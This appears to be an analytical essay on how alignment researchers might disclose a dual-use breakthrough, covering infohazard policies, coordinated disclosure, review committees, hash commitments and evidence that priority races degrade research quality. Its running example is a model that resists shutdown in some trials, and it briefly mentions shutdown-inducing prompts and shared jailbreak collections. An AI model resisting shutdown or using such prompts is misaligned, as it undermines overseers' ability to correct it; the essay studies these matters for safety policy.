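MIRI became known for keeping its research private, but in 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. By December 2025, according to MIRI (2025), it was mainly warning the public about superintelligence and working out how governments could halt its development, while still supporting a small amount of in-house alignment research. It has also launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. MIRI's strategy update describes candour as a good default for this work.

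### Other ways of keeping results private

Conjecture, the company that kept quiet about chain-of-thought prompting, adopted a written policy on dangerous information in 2022. Its founders had found such information hard to handle at EleutherAI, an open-source research community open to anyone. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers information that would speed up the arrival of AGI, which the company assumes some of its alignment projects will produce.

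Employees therefore mark every project as secret, private or public. They may share a secret project only with particular individuals and a private one only with particular groups. They can discuss a public project with anyone, though they should still use discretion. Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, employees also shouldn't volunteer that they are keeping a secret. If somebody asks directly, they should say that they are following a policy that hides some things, and explain why.

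Unlike a general default of silence, labels give people a clear answer about each project, which Kwa's team lacked. They work less well when a project changes partway through. For example, a team could start on a harmless question about shutdown and discover the better instruction-following along the way.

Independent researchers have no company policy to follow, and strict withholders admit that there is no established channel for them to share dangerous results privately. They advise anyone without trusted colleagues to tell nobody. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* suggests a personal norm of not passing on information that the person who shared it considers dangerous, even if the recipient thinks it harmless. This would make private sharing easier, because someone known to follow the norm becomes mostly safe to confide in.

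The protection is incomplete because listeners can still use the idea in their own AI research. They may also rediscover it half-consciously and feel free to publish it as their own, which is a serious drawback for a researcher who cares about priority as well as safety.

Another approach is to work openly at first and stop if the work succeeds. Soares has proposed something like this for interpretability. As quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, he supports the research but doesn't think all of it should stay open indefinitely, and he encourages researchers to close it if they come to understand AI systems well enough to significantly advance capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, also advise caution in interpretability. They suggest choosing a safer topic, or a safer question within the field, and showing risky results only to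 selected people. They draw that last piece of advice from a longer essay, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*

Kwa came to a similar view about his own team's work. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so the team could have stayed public until its results became impressive and then gone private. The team would then have had outside criticism during the long period when it had nothing dangerous to hide.

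I think this is the most sensible form of withholding for someone who doesn't yet have a breakthrough, but it has two weaknesses. By the time the results look dangerous, other people may have learned enough from the earlier papers to take the next step. And a group that publishes regularly and then suddenly stops gives its rivals a strong hint that it has found something.

### How much safety research has sped up AI

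Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, is the best-known example of a safety method that helped capabilities. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This let OpenAI turn models that only continued text into a generally useful product. Critics conclude that alignment research has already brought powerful AI closer by making it profitable.

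The example leaves little doubt that an alignment method can be worth a great deal commercially. It is harder to say how much the method sped up AI development. Companies had good reason to want models that did as users asked, and would have looked for a way to train them even if safety researchers had not been involved. Christiano is among those who doubt that the method affected timelines as much as critics suppose. He has an interest in the answer because he helped invent the method, but he also knows its history better than most critics do.

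This case is even weaker evidence about the effect of publication. OpenAI developed the method and also sold the product, so it could have done both without publishing a paper. If the alignment research did speed up AI, it was largely because the researchers worked at a company that could use their results at once. A researcher who plans to give her method privately to a frontier developer therefore has at least as much reason to worry as one who plans to post it online.

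Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every alignment researcher, and that the two groups are equally able. If every alignment researcher switched to capability work full time, capability research would go about 10% faster. The help they give it by accident should speed it up by much less. If they all stopped publishing, and alignment research slowed by half as a result, the field would lose far more than it gained.

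Much of the argument depends on the halving, which is only a guess. But even if the true figure were 20%, silence across the whole field would make sense only if alignment researchers were unusually good at advancing capabilities without trying, or if a lost month of preparation mattered much more than a month of alignment progress. Human feedback is the obvious candidate for an unintended advance in capabilities. People on both sides keep citing it, which suggests that there aren't many other examples.

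Ideas also spread less easily than people who favor withholding tend to assume. Machine learning researchers see far more proposals than they can try, and they ignore most of those that lack strong experiments or a famous name. Even experts find it difficult to predict which will work. Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training, arguably succeeded for reasons other than the ones its inventors had in mind. A lot of work on Bayesian neural networks, which are designed to estimate their own uncertainty, proved to be of little use. Knowledge of which ideas work is scarce, and an alignment researcher who posts an untested idea about capabilities reveals almost none of it.

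This is little comfort to someone with a real breakthrough. Alignment researchers won't believe her without strong experiments, and the same experiments will convince capability researchers. If the method makes models more useful, her results will probably show by how much. Ordinary papers that nobody picked up, and any average over them, are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to hers. There's also no record of withheld breakthroughs to learn from, because if somebody has kept one secret, nobody else knows what good or harm the secrecy did.

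A researcher can at least test whether her own alignment method makes models more capable. Before telling many people about it, she could train two models that are identical except for the method and compare them on ordinary tests of reasoning, programming and instruction-following. A large improvement would suggest that companies will want the method for reasons unrelated to safety. A small improvement would be less informative, because the method might help more in larger models than she can afford to train, or might give a competitor an idea that works better than her own.

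## The case for review before release

Even with a good test for side effects, the researcher is still judging her own work, and she has reasons to misjudge it in both directions. She could instead show the result to a few people competent to find its errors and dangers, then publish as much as is safe. People who favor strict withholding already allow some sharing with trusted colleagues, and people who want developers to have the method can usually wait for a check. The two groups disagree about who should do the checking and who then decides what the public sees.

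### The model from software security

Software security has a well-established practice of this kind, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw that would let attackers into a program reports it privately to the company that makes it. She also sets a date for publishing the flaw, whether or not the company has fixed it by then. The delay protects users while the company works on a fix, and the deadline stops the company from ignoring her.

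OpenAI adopted this model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages and called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics of the policy drew on the same field. For *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed one of two master's students who had built and published their own version of GPT-2. He objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

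Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the lessons of software security apply directly to their field. They ask whether a publication helps people who would misuse the knowledge more than it helps people trying to prevent misuse. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy would have achieved little.

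Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only completely effective remedy he saw was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Much misuse of AI also has no easy fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

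They were writing mainly about deliberate misuse. The analogy is even weaker for an alignment breakthrough, where the main worry is faster AI development. A software company can repair the flaw in its program and gains nothing from attacking its own customers, but a frontier developer that receives an alignment method is both the defender and the source of the danger, because it can use the method to make its systems safer and also to get ahead of its competitors.

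Waiting also helps less than it does with software flaws. The software researcher can publish after a month or two because a patch probably exists by then, but a training method that makes models more useful will still do so after 90 days. Our researcher can use a delay to find mistakes and let several developers prepare, but she can't count on a fixed date to make publication safe. The software approach would suit her better if she had found a flaw, such as a prompt that makes one company's model resist shutdown, because the company could retrain the model before she told anyone else.

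Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common argument for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If everyone with a dangerous result expects a rival to publish it, they will all publish. But one person's restraint doesn't make anybody else hold back, so the question makes more sense for a reviewer who can apply the same standard to many people's results.

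### A ladder of disclosure

If a fixed timetable can't determine when publication is safe, somebody has to decide case by case. The ECAISA standards in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, set out a detailed way to do this, starting with four levels of disclosure.

Suppose our researcher tests the shutdown method on a model that used to resist shutdown in 140 of 1,000 trials. The model now resists in two, and it also follows long instructions more closely.

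| Level | What ECAISA has the author release | What she would release |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | To everyone: code, data where the law allows, the tests, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain | The training code, the shutdown tests and all the results |
| L1, public with redactions | To everyone: the same material without the prompts, weights or attack details that bear on capabilities, and with a logged reason for the redactions | The paper, tests and results, without the trained model |
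| L2, controlled access | To vetted replicators or red-teamers (people who try to make a system fail): the sensitive material, under agreed terms | The code and the trained model, to two or three outside teams |
| L3, delayed release | To everyone: the fact that the material exists and the reason for withholding it, with the material itself to follow once the risk falls or safeguards exist | A short notice now and the method later |

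She could use different levels for different parts of the work, but L1 would help her little. The redactions ECAISA describes mostly remove things a reader could run or copy, whereas the sensitive part of her result is an idea that might fit in one paragraph.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain that trained weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train a model, code to less skilled programmers, and a strong scientific insight to highly capable groups that couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Frontier developers are such groups, so a researcher who held back the code and weights but explained the idea would keep her method from hobbyists and give it to the companies that could do most with it.

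She would therefore start at L2, with a few outside teams, and post an L3 notice for everyone else. If she wrote in the notice that she was withholding a training method because it improved instruction-following, competitors would learn that such a method exists and roughly where to look. A vaguer notice would reveal less, but it would also give readers less to hold her to.

### How much evidence, and who decides

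ECAISA also asks for more evidence when more depends on a claim. It sorts claims into four tiers:

- T0 covers early ideas. The author labels conjectures as conjectures, keeps a list of uncertainties and declares conflicts of interest.
- T1 covers experimental claims meant to steer research. The author plans the analysis in advance, reports failures as well as successes, and supplies what others need to repeat the work.
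- T2 covers claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure. Another team must replicate the result or make a serious attempt to break it. The author also provides a red-team report and an audit of the uncertainties, and uses the disclosure ladder.
- T3 covers claims that somebody uses to justify deploying a system or making policy. All eight of ECAISA's principles apply, apart from documented exceptions for hazardous information.

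An alignment breakthrough is at least a T2 claim, and it would become T3 as soon as a company relied on it. So our researcher couldn't meet the standard alone, however careful she was, which gives her a reason to describe the work as T1. ECAISA includes a lottery that sends a fixed share of claims for outside checking, partly to stop authors from understating their claims. But the lottery draws only from T2 and T3, so a breakthrough that passed as T1 would not be drawn.

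To withhold material, she would need a committee's approval. At a minimum, the committee consists of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A T3 claim needs a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments on people. The members sign a form that covers five points:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
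- how likely the harm is and how bad it would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of the ladder applies
- when, or under what condition, the committee will look again

A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. The members then sign a public log entry that gives the level, the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsidering the decision. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

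The author has to state in the paper exactly what she is withholding, why, what safeguards apply and how a qualified person can get access, and when or under what condition she will reconsider. These are good requirements even for someone who ignores the rest of ECAISA. They make researchers justify withholding a result, whereas MIRI's policy made them justify releasing it.

The form doesn't address our researcher's main worry well, though. It covers misuse, and a company that uses her method to sell a better product isn't misusing it. The committee would have to add a question about whether publication would speed up AI development, which is harder to answer.

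*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* acknowledges that ECAISA is unproven, since the paper's small audit of published work tested only whether people could apply the scoring. It also acknowledges that a company that adopted the standards alone would lose ground to competitors. It suggests that conferences, funders and regulators could each require the standards, and that funders could spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. That money might matter more than the rules to someone without an institution, because replicators need to be paid and may need a lot of computing power.

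*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes something similar for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Authors would show sensitive evidence to a confidential panel or an approved auditor, and the panel could overrule an author who exaggerated how sensitive it was. If the evidence were too sensitive even for the panel, the author could mention it as background but couldn't base a paper's main result on it. This would be a good rule for alignment breakthroughs too, because other people have little reason to believe a researcher who shows her evidence to nobody, even if she has excellent reasons for withholding it.

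Governments could also make review compulsory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a scheme in which high-risk organisations and researchers would submit results before publication to an authority, which would check that the work wasn't restricted research. American law has precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of patent applications that affect national security. A compulsory scheme would bind rivals that could ignore a voluntary one. But an authority that can stop publication could also keep a good alignment method for its own government, so the scheme would need a rule about who can use the results it withholds.

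### Whether researchers would accept review

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in September and October 2019. They contacted 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted to give it more priority.

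The question defined review as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Someone can favour such discussions without wanting them to end in secrecy. In the same survey, 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. So most respondents were willing to let researchers hold back the model, but not the idea. For the shutdown method, a review committee might want to hold back the idea itself.

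The survey results are seven years old, from a time when OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was the field's main example, and 83% of the people surveyed didn't reply. Still, the results suggest that some form of review wasn't a fringe idea among machine learning researchers. NeurIPS tried a form of it in 2020, when it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them.

### Where a lone researcher can send a result

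In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) consider dual-use alignment findings, which could both reduce large-scale risks and speed up dangerous capabilities. They suggest sharing some of these only with people working directly on safeguards for powerful AI systems. They accept that restricting access conflicts with scientific openness and makes a finding harder to check and build on, and they think it will often be the wrong choice.

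Another difficulty is that many of the people who build safeguards work for frontier developers. A company's safety team might keep a method from its colleagues for a while, but it would have to tell them before the company could use it to train its next model.

Reviewers may also fail to see that a finding is dual-use. Guest and colleagues mention a 2023 capability paper on letting models handle longer texts, whose authors wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. A reviewer of the interpretability work would have had to foresee how researchers in another part of the field would use it.

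In 2023, Guest and colleagues named two organisations that had expressed some intention to help with this kind of sharing: the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum. Almost three years later, there still seems to be no agreed body that an individual can send an alignment result to.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement is between its member companies. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, these companies have exchanged "enhanced safety protocols" as well as security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), so they may already share some safety methods. A LessWrong comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that the Forum could help companies share safety research with each other without fully publishing it. That would be useful, but it wouldn't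 help an outsider who has a new training method.

Other efforts aim to improve publication rather than to receive results in private. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* gives six recommendations for publishing new research responsibly. *An alignment journal features and policies* says that informal review of safety research is extremely uneven, and that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert attention. According to *An alignment journal coming soon*, the planned journal would pay its reviewers and credit them by name. This could attract better reviewers.

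Biosecurity is a little further ahead. In *How to disclose a new x risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the biosecurity team at the funder Open Philanthropy offers to help with questions about hazardous information. People can contact the team through a short form, anonymously if they wish. This is only an offer from one funder's staff, but it gives people with a worrying biological finding someone to contact.

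An alignment researcher has to choose her own reviewers, starting with how many to ask. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a fatal mistake and a 3% chance of letting the method leak. Five reviewers would find the mistake about 83% of the time and leak the method about 14% of the time. Twenty reviewers would almost certainly find the mistake, but they would leak the method about 46% of the time.

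The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a small group is better for anything dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' chances are independent. Five friends who share the researcher's assumptions will tend to miss the same things. She would do better with somebody who has trained large models and can judge the capability side, a sceptic, and at least one person who gains nothing if she is right.

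She should also agree with them beforehand on what they may say in public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers what outside evaluators might disclose after privately assessing an AI company: nothing, only that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. One possible agreement lets the company stop the evaluators from publishing their findings, but not from saying that they did an assessment. If our researcher accepted the same condition, she couldn't quietly try one reviewer after another and mention only those who liked the method.

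### Claiming priority without disclosing the result

Review may take months and exposes the result to possible rivals. A researcher worried about being scooped will be tempted to skip review unless she can first prove that she had the result.

Scientists used to prove priority before publishing by depositing sealed notes. In November 1772, Antoine Lavoisier left one with the French Academy of Sciences, recording that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. The Academy opened it the following May. The method worked because people trusted the Academy to date the note and keep it sealed.

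A sealed note can preserve a researcher's claim to a result, but nobody else can use the result until the note is opened. In 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent the French Academy of Sciences a sealed note on random processes. He died a few months later. When the Academy opened the note in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated important results that Kiyosi Itô later reached independently.

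A hash commitment does the same job without a trusted institution. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, a single changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file. The researcher would proceed as follows:

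1. She writes a document that describes the method in enough detail for others to use it, and puts her name in it.
2. She adds a long random string of characters.
3. She runs the document and the string through the hash function together and posts the fingerprint somewhere that records the date and doesn't let her change it later.
4. She keeps the document and the string exactly as they are. If she loses either, or edits a word, the fingerprint becomes useless.
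5. When she is ready, she publishes both. Anyone can run the same function and see whether the fingerprint matches.

The random string keeps a rival from guessing what she wrote. If she had committed to one short sentence without it, a rival could run thousands of likely sentences through the function until one matched. Her name in the document protects her from a rival who copies the fingerprint and later claims to have written the document.

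To cheat, she would need two different documents with the same fingerprint. With SHA-256, the best known general method of finding them takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any existing computer could make. A matching fingerprint is therefore very strong evidence that the document existed when she posted the fingerprint.

A posted fingerprint is no evidence that the method works, or that the researcher who posted it was the only person to think of it. She could have copied a colleague's draft and put her own name on it. She could also commit to many ideas and reveal only one that turns out to be right. Suppose somebody writes down 50 guesses about how to align AI, each with a 2% chance of being right, and posts a fingerprint of each from a different account. There is about a 64% chance that at least one guess is right.

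Readers should give more weight to a commitment that contains full experimental results, because 50 sets of experiments are much harder to produce than 50 guesses. Reviewers can help by publicly confirming that the document they examined matches the posted fingerprint. ECAISA uses fingerprints for another purpose. Authors publish the fingerprints of their main files so that other people can tell if they later alter one.

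Even an honest commitment may not earn a researcher the credit, because the priority rule rewards publication and a fingerprint reveals only that she has a file. If a rival publishes the method while she is waiting for her reviewers, she can prove that she had it earlier, but other researchers will have learned it from the rival.

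## Whether competition to be first produces premature claims

A researcher who can't secure credit with a fingerprint can still secure it by publishing before her reviewers have finished. How tempting this is depends on what she gains by being first and what happens to her if the result is wrong.

### Why science rewards only the first finder

Anyone can use a scientific finding once it is public, so the person who found it can't easily charge for it. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrasted scientists, who add to a public stock of knowledge, with technologists, who want the profits from a discovery. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), like Merton, saw the priority rule as an incentive to disclose. The rule is also easy to apply, since nobody has to measure how hard each scientist worked, and a second announcement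 of the same fact adds little.

The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a different reason in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argues that the priority rule, like any system of scientific rewards, divides resources among research programmes, and that it sometimes does this especially well. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine people are working on an approach with a 60% chance of success, and nobody is working on another with a 20% chance. A tenth person of equal ability has about a 6% chance of getting the credit if she joins the nine, and a 20% chance if she tries the neglected approach. She also does more good there, even if she cares only about credit. This incentive to try neglected approaches would be useful in alignment, where nobody knows which approach will work.

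But the rule also rewards scientists for staying silent until they publish. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, discusses a later argument by Strevens that scientists have every reason to share a discovery once they have made it, and every reason to hide their data and half-formed ideas until then. All of them would be better off if everybody shared, but each does best by hiding while the others share. Strevens concludes that they need an enforced agreement to share.

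Heesen replies that scientists can often get credit for part of a discovery. In his model, they race through the stages of a project in a fixed order. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it and get the credit, but then her rivals can move on to the next stage too. She can also keep it secret and start on the next stage while they are still working on the one she finished.

In one of his examples, two equally fast scientists compete on a project with two stages. Each stage is worth 16 units of credit, but the first takes, on average, three times as long as the second. One scientist has just finished the first stage, and her rival publishes each stage he completes.

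- If she publishes, she collects 16 units and has an even chance of winning the other 16. She can expect 24.
- If she keeps quiet, she has a three-in-four chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, in which case she collects all 32. Otherwise he publishes the first stage, and she still has an even chance of winning the last 16. She can expect 26.

She therefore hides her result, and her rival has the same reason to hide his. The difficult stage earns too little credit to make publishing the better choice. If credit were proportional to difficulty, with 24 units for the difficult stage and 8 for the easy one, she could expect 28 units from publishing and 25 from staying silent. Heesen proves that credit-seeking scientists will publish each stage as soon as they complete it, provided that earlier stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty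 as later ones. This holds for any number of scientists and stages.

Alignment may well fail that condition. People would remember whoever solved the problem much better than whoever took the difficult early steps, so researchers have a reason to hold early steps back. In physics, Schawlow and Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one, and they seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper spurred on other teams. A group that avoids this by hiding its early steps and announcing everything at once will have had no outside criticism of those steps.

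The model explains when scientists share results, but not how carefully they check them, because it assumes that every completed stage is correct.

### How long a racing researcher keeps checking

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how a race affects checking. Our researcher believes she has a breakthrough, but at first there is only a 10% chance that she is right. After t months of finding and fixing mistakes, her claim is right with probability

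p = 1 − 0.9e<sup>−t</sup>

If rivals publish first at a rate of r per month, the chance that a researcher can still be first after t months is e<sup>−rt</sup>. She gets a payoff of 1 if she is both right and first, and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is p × e<sup>−rt</sup>, where p is the probability that she is right.

An extra day of checking makes her more likely to be right, but a rival may publish that day. The chance that she is right grows at a rate of 1 − p per month, while the risk of losing the race costs her r × p per month. She should stop checking when the two are equal, which happens when

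1 − p = r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.1, a rival takes ten months to publish on average, and she checks for 2.3 months and is right 91% of the time. If r is 1, a rival takes one month on average, and she checks for only 0.6 months and is right 50% of the time. Even an honest, competent researcher could behave this way, because she isn't penalized for a wrong claim and gains nothing if a rival publishes first.

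Now suppose she loses 4 units through damage to her reputation if her claim is wrong. The stopping point becomes 1 − p = r / (5(1 + r)). Even in the fast race, she now checks for 2.2 months and is right 90% of the time. The table also includes a case in which other people expose only a quarter of wrong claims, so she expects to lose 1 unit per wrong claim instead of 4.

| Average time before a rival publishes | Cost of a wrong claim | Months of checking | Chance she is right | Chance she is first |
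|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | None | 2.3 | 91% | 80% |
| 1 month | None | 0.6 | 50% | 56% |
| 1 month | 4 units, every time | 2.2 | 90% | 11% |
| 1 month | 4 units, one time in four | 1.3 | 75% | 28% |

A penalty makes her more careful only by making her slower. If her rivals face the same penalty, they slow down too, and she has a better chance than the table suggests. If they don't, the first claim the public sees will usually come from someone with less to lose by being wrong.

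Anonymous claimants and outsiders are often in that position. Someone who posts under a false name can abandon the name if the claim fails. An outsider who uses her real name has no standing in the field to lose, and perhaps no job or grant that depends on it. The penalty for them is close to zero, so the 50% row applies.

The penalty for a premature claim is often weak, even for established scientists. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, point out that scientists are rewarded on publication but punished only later, if someone tries and fails to replicate the work. In psychology, most published studies are never replicated, and those that fail replication continue to be cited. The *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) similarly says that the rewards of a high-profile paper might sometimes outweigh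 the risks of sloppy work. It adds that a result can be more valuable to its discoverers if other groups find it hard to replicate, which gives the discoverers a reason not to help anyone check it.

Readers can protect themselves by ignoring claims from people with nothing to lose. This reduces the reward for making such claims, but readers will also miss an unknown researcher who is right. She could make her claim more believable by accepting a penalty if she is wrong, such as paying a large sum to anyone who breaks her method.

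### Evidence that races reduce quality

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after whoever described it first encouraged "hasty and careless work". To test whether rewards for being first have this effect, Tiokhin and Derex had 260 students at Arizona State University play a computer game. In each round, players saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue. They could uncover one tile a second and had to guess which colour was more common.

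In the ordinary version, players had 20 minutes to get through as many grids as they liked. They earned 15 cents for each right guess and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. In the competitive version, each player raced against the recorded performance of an earlier player and could earn nothing on a grid that the earlier player had already guessed correctly.

Players in the competitive version uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly (3 to 11). Two further groups had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so a player could also beat a rival by working faster. Competition again reduced the number of tiles uncovered by 3.1 and accuracy by 7 points, but it didn't noticeably speed up the arithmetic. Earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder. Tiokhin and Derex suggest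 their players may have guessed sooner instead because that took less effort.

The journal had approved the hypotheses and analysis before Tiokhin and Derex collected the data, so they couldn't have picked the most flattering result afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that a race can make people answer with less information, even when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. It's a poor guide to the size of the effect in science, because the players couldn't switch to a less crowded problem and a mistake on one grid didn't harm their work on the next. Tiokhin and Derex suspect that people would be more careful if later problems depended on earlier answers.

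In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied real scientific races using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The archive has objective scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein. They used what scientists would have known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

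The more promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity in case promising proteins are harder to work on, and the results changed little. They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These teams care less about priority, and only about 20% of their structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among these teams, as expected if competition was the cause. In a separate survey experiment,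 researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

If alignment follows the same pattern, the most important results, and breakthroughs above all, will attract the most competitors and get the least careful work.

The harm in structural biology was limited because other scientists could redo the work. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science" and the Balance between Private Property*, defends rapid disclosure partly because it lets others quickly discard unreliable findings. Roughly the same thing happened with the proteins, as later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, though at about $120,000 a structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. But a poor protein structure is often an imprecise version of the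 correct one, whereas a premature alignment claim may be entirely wrong, and a company may act on it before anyone repeats the work.

### What it costs to come second

Researchers have less reason to rush if coming second doesn't hurt them much. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same archive to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either had seen the other's. Scientists deposit a structure some months before it becomes public, so the records include work that rivals scooped at the last moment.

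The losing papers were only 2.6% less likely to be published, but they were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals and received 21% fewer citations. The loser received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the rewards were far from winner-take-all. Scooped scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and the loss was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans.

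These figures are for teams that had already finished their work. Top journals rarely accepted papers that were scooped before submission, so a researcher who is still checking results has more reason to fear being scooped.

Scientists also overestimate the danger of being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of a scoop between submission and publication at 27%, when the true figure was about 3%. They expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

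This mistake could make researchers rush much more than they need to. In the illustration at the fast rate, with no penalty for error, the researcher checks for 1.6 months and is right 81% of the time if a correct claim that comes second earns 41% of the full reward, as the surveyed scientists expected. If it earns 79%, as the citation figures suggest, she has no reason to cut her checking short, because the illustration includes no disadvantage to waiting other than the risk of coming second.

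Some journals have tried to make publishing second more worthwhile. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* offer scoop protection, which lets researchers publish a finding identical to one that has already appeared in the same journal. The *PLOS Biology* editors wrote that many of them knew researchers who had rushed into print without all the necessary controls because they feared being beaten. The planned alignment journal could easily adopt the same policy. It would help less in a field where people announce results on forums and preprint sites, because journal publication wouldn't guarantee the second team readers' attention.

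Heesen suggests giving more credit for smaller publications and for sharing crucial details. In alignment, this could mean funding and promoting people for careful partial results, so that they don't have to wait until they can claim to have solved the whole problem.

### What carries over to alignment

A protein structure has one right answer, so a second paper on it mostly confirms the first. Alignment researchers rarely work on exactly the same method, and a second method that works would still be very valuable. Coming second should therefore matter less in alignment, which should give researchers more time to check their results. But only one group can be the first to solve alignment, and a researcher who wants to be first is in something closer to the winner-take-all race in the illustration.

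The lack of any agreed test of success strongly encourages premature claims, partly because checking takes longer. Suppose our researcher needs four times as long to reach the same confidence, and wrong claims carry no penalty. At the slow rate, where a rival takes ten months on average, she checks for 4.6 months instead of 2.3, but is right only 71% of the time instead of 91%. At the fast rate, she stops checking after about two weeks and is right 20% of the time.

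Another reason is that nobody reliably exposes mistakes in alignment research. In Tiokhin and Derex's game, the computer checked every guess immediately, and a rival's wrong guess left the reward available. Their calculations show that a player facing a very hasty rival does best by uncovering many tiles before guessing, because the rival will often be wrong. In alignment, waiting for a hasty rival to fail is a much worse plan, because the rival may keep the credit for years if nobody can prove the claim false.

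Short deadlines also encourage haste, but less than people might think. Suppose a researcher gives AGI an even chance of arriving within two years, and believes that her result will be worthless afterwards. In the illustration, this has the same effect as a rival with about a 3% chance of publishing each month. If that is her only reason to hurry, she checks for about 3.5 months and is right 97% of the time. If she shortens the two years to six months, she still checks for 2.2 months and is right 90% of the time. A deadline is therefore a poor reason to skip a month of testing, though it is a good reason not to spend years on a paper. A researcher who says she can't wait because AGI is close may be hurrying because she is worried about a rival.

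Large funding can encourage premature claims or help prevent them. It makes a claimed solution more valuable and draws in more competing teams, both of which were associated with faster and poorer work in Hill and Stein's studies. But funders can also pay other people to replicate results, or give researchers secure jobs that don't depend on coming first, as in the structural genomics groups. Funding whoever announces a breakthrough will encourage haste, and without an agreed test, funders can easily mistake an unproven claim for a real solution.

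Many alignment researchers care more about solving the problem than about getting the credit, which should make them more careful. A rival's correct solution serves their goal as well as their own would, whereas publishing a mistaken one could mislead a company and set that goal back. The weaker effect among the structural genomics groups supports this, although those scientists differed from the others in their jobs as well as their motives. Good motives don't entirely remove the pressure to publish early. A researcher who believes she can prevent a catastrophe will find it hard to wait for reviewers, and she may also need a visible success to get her next grant.

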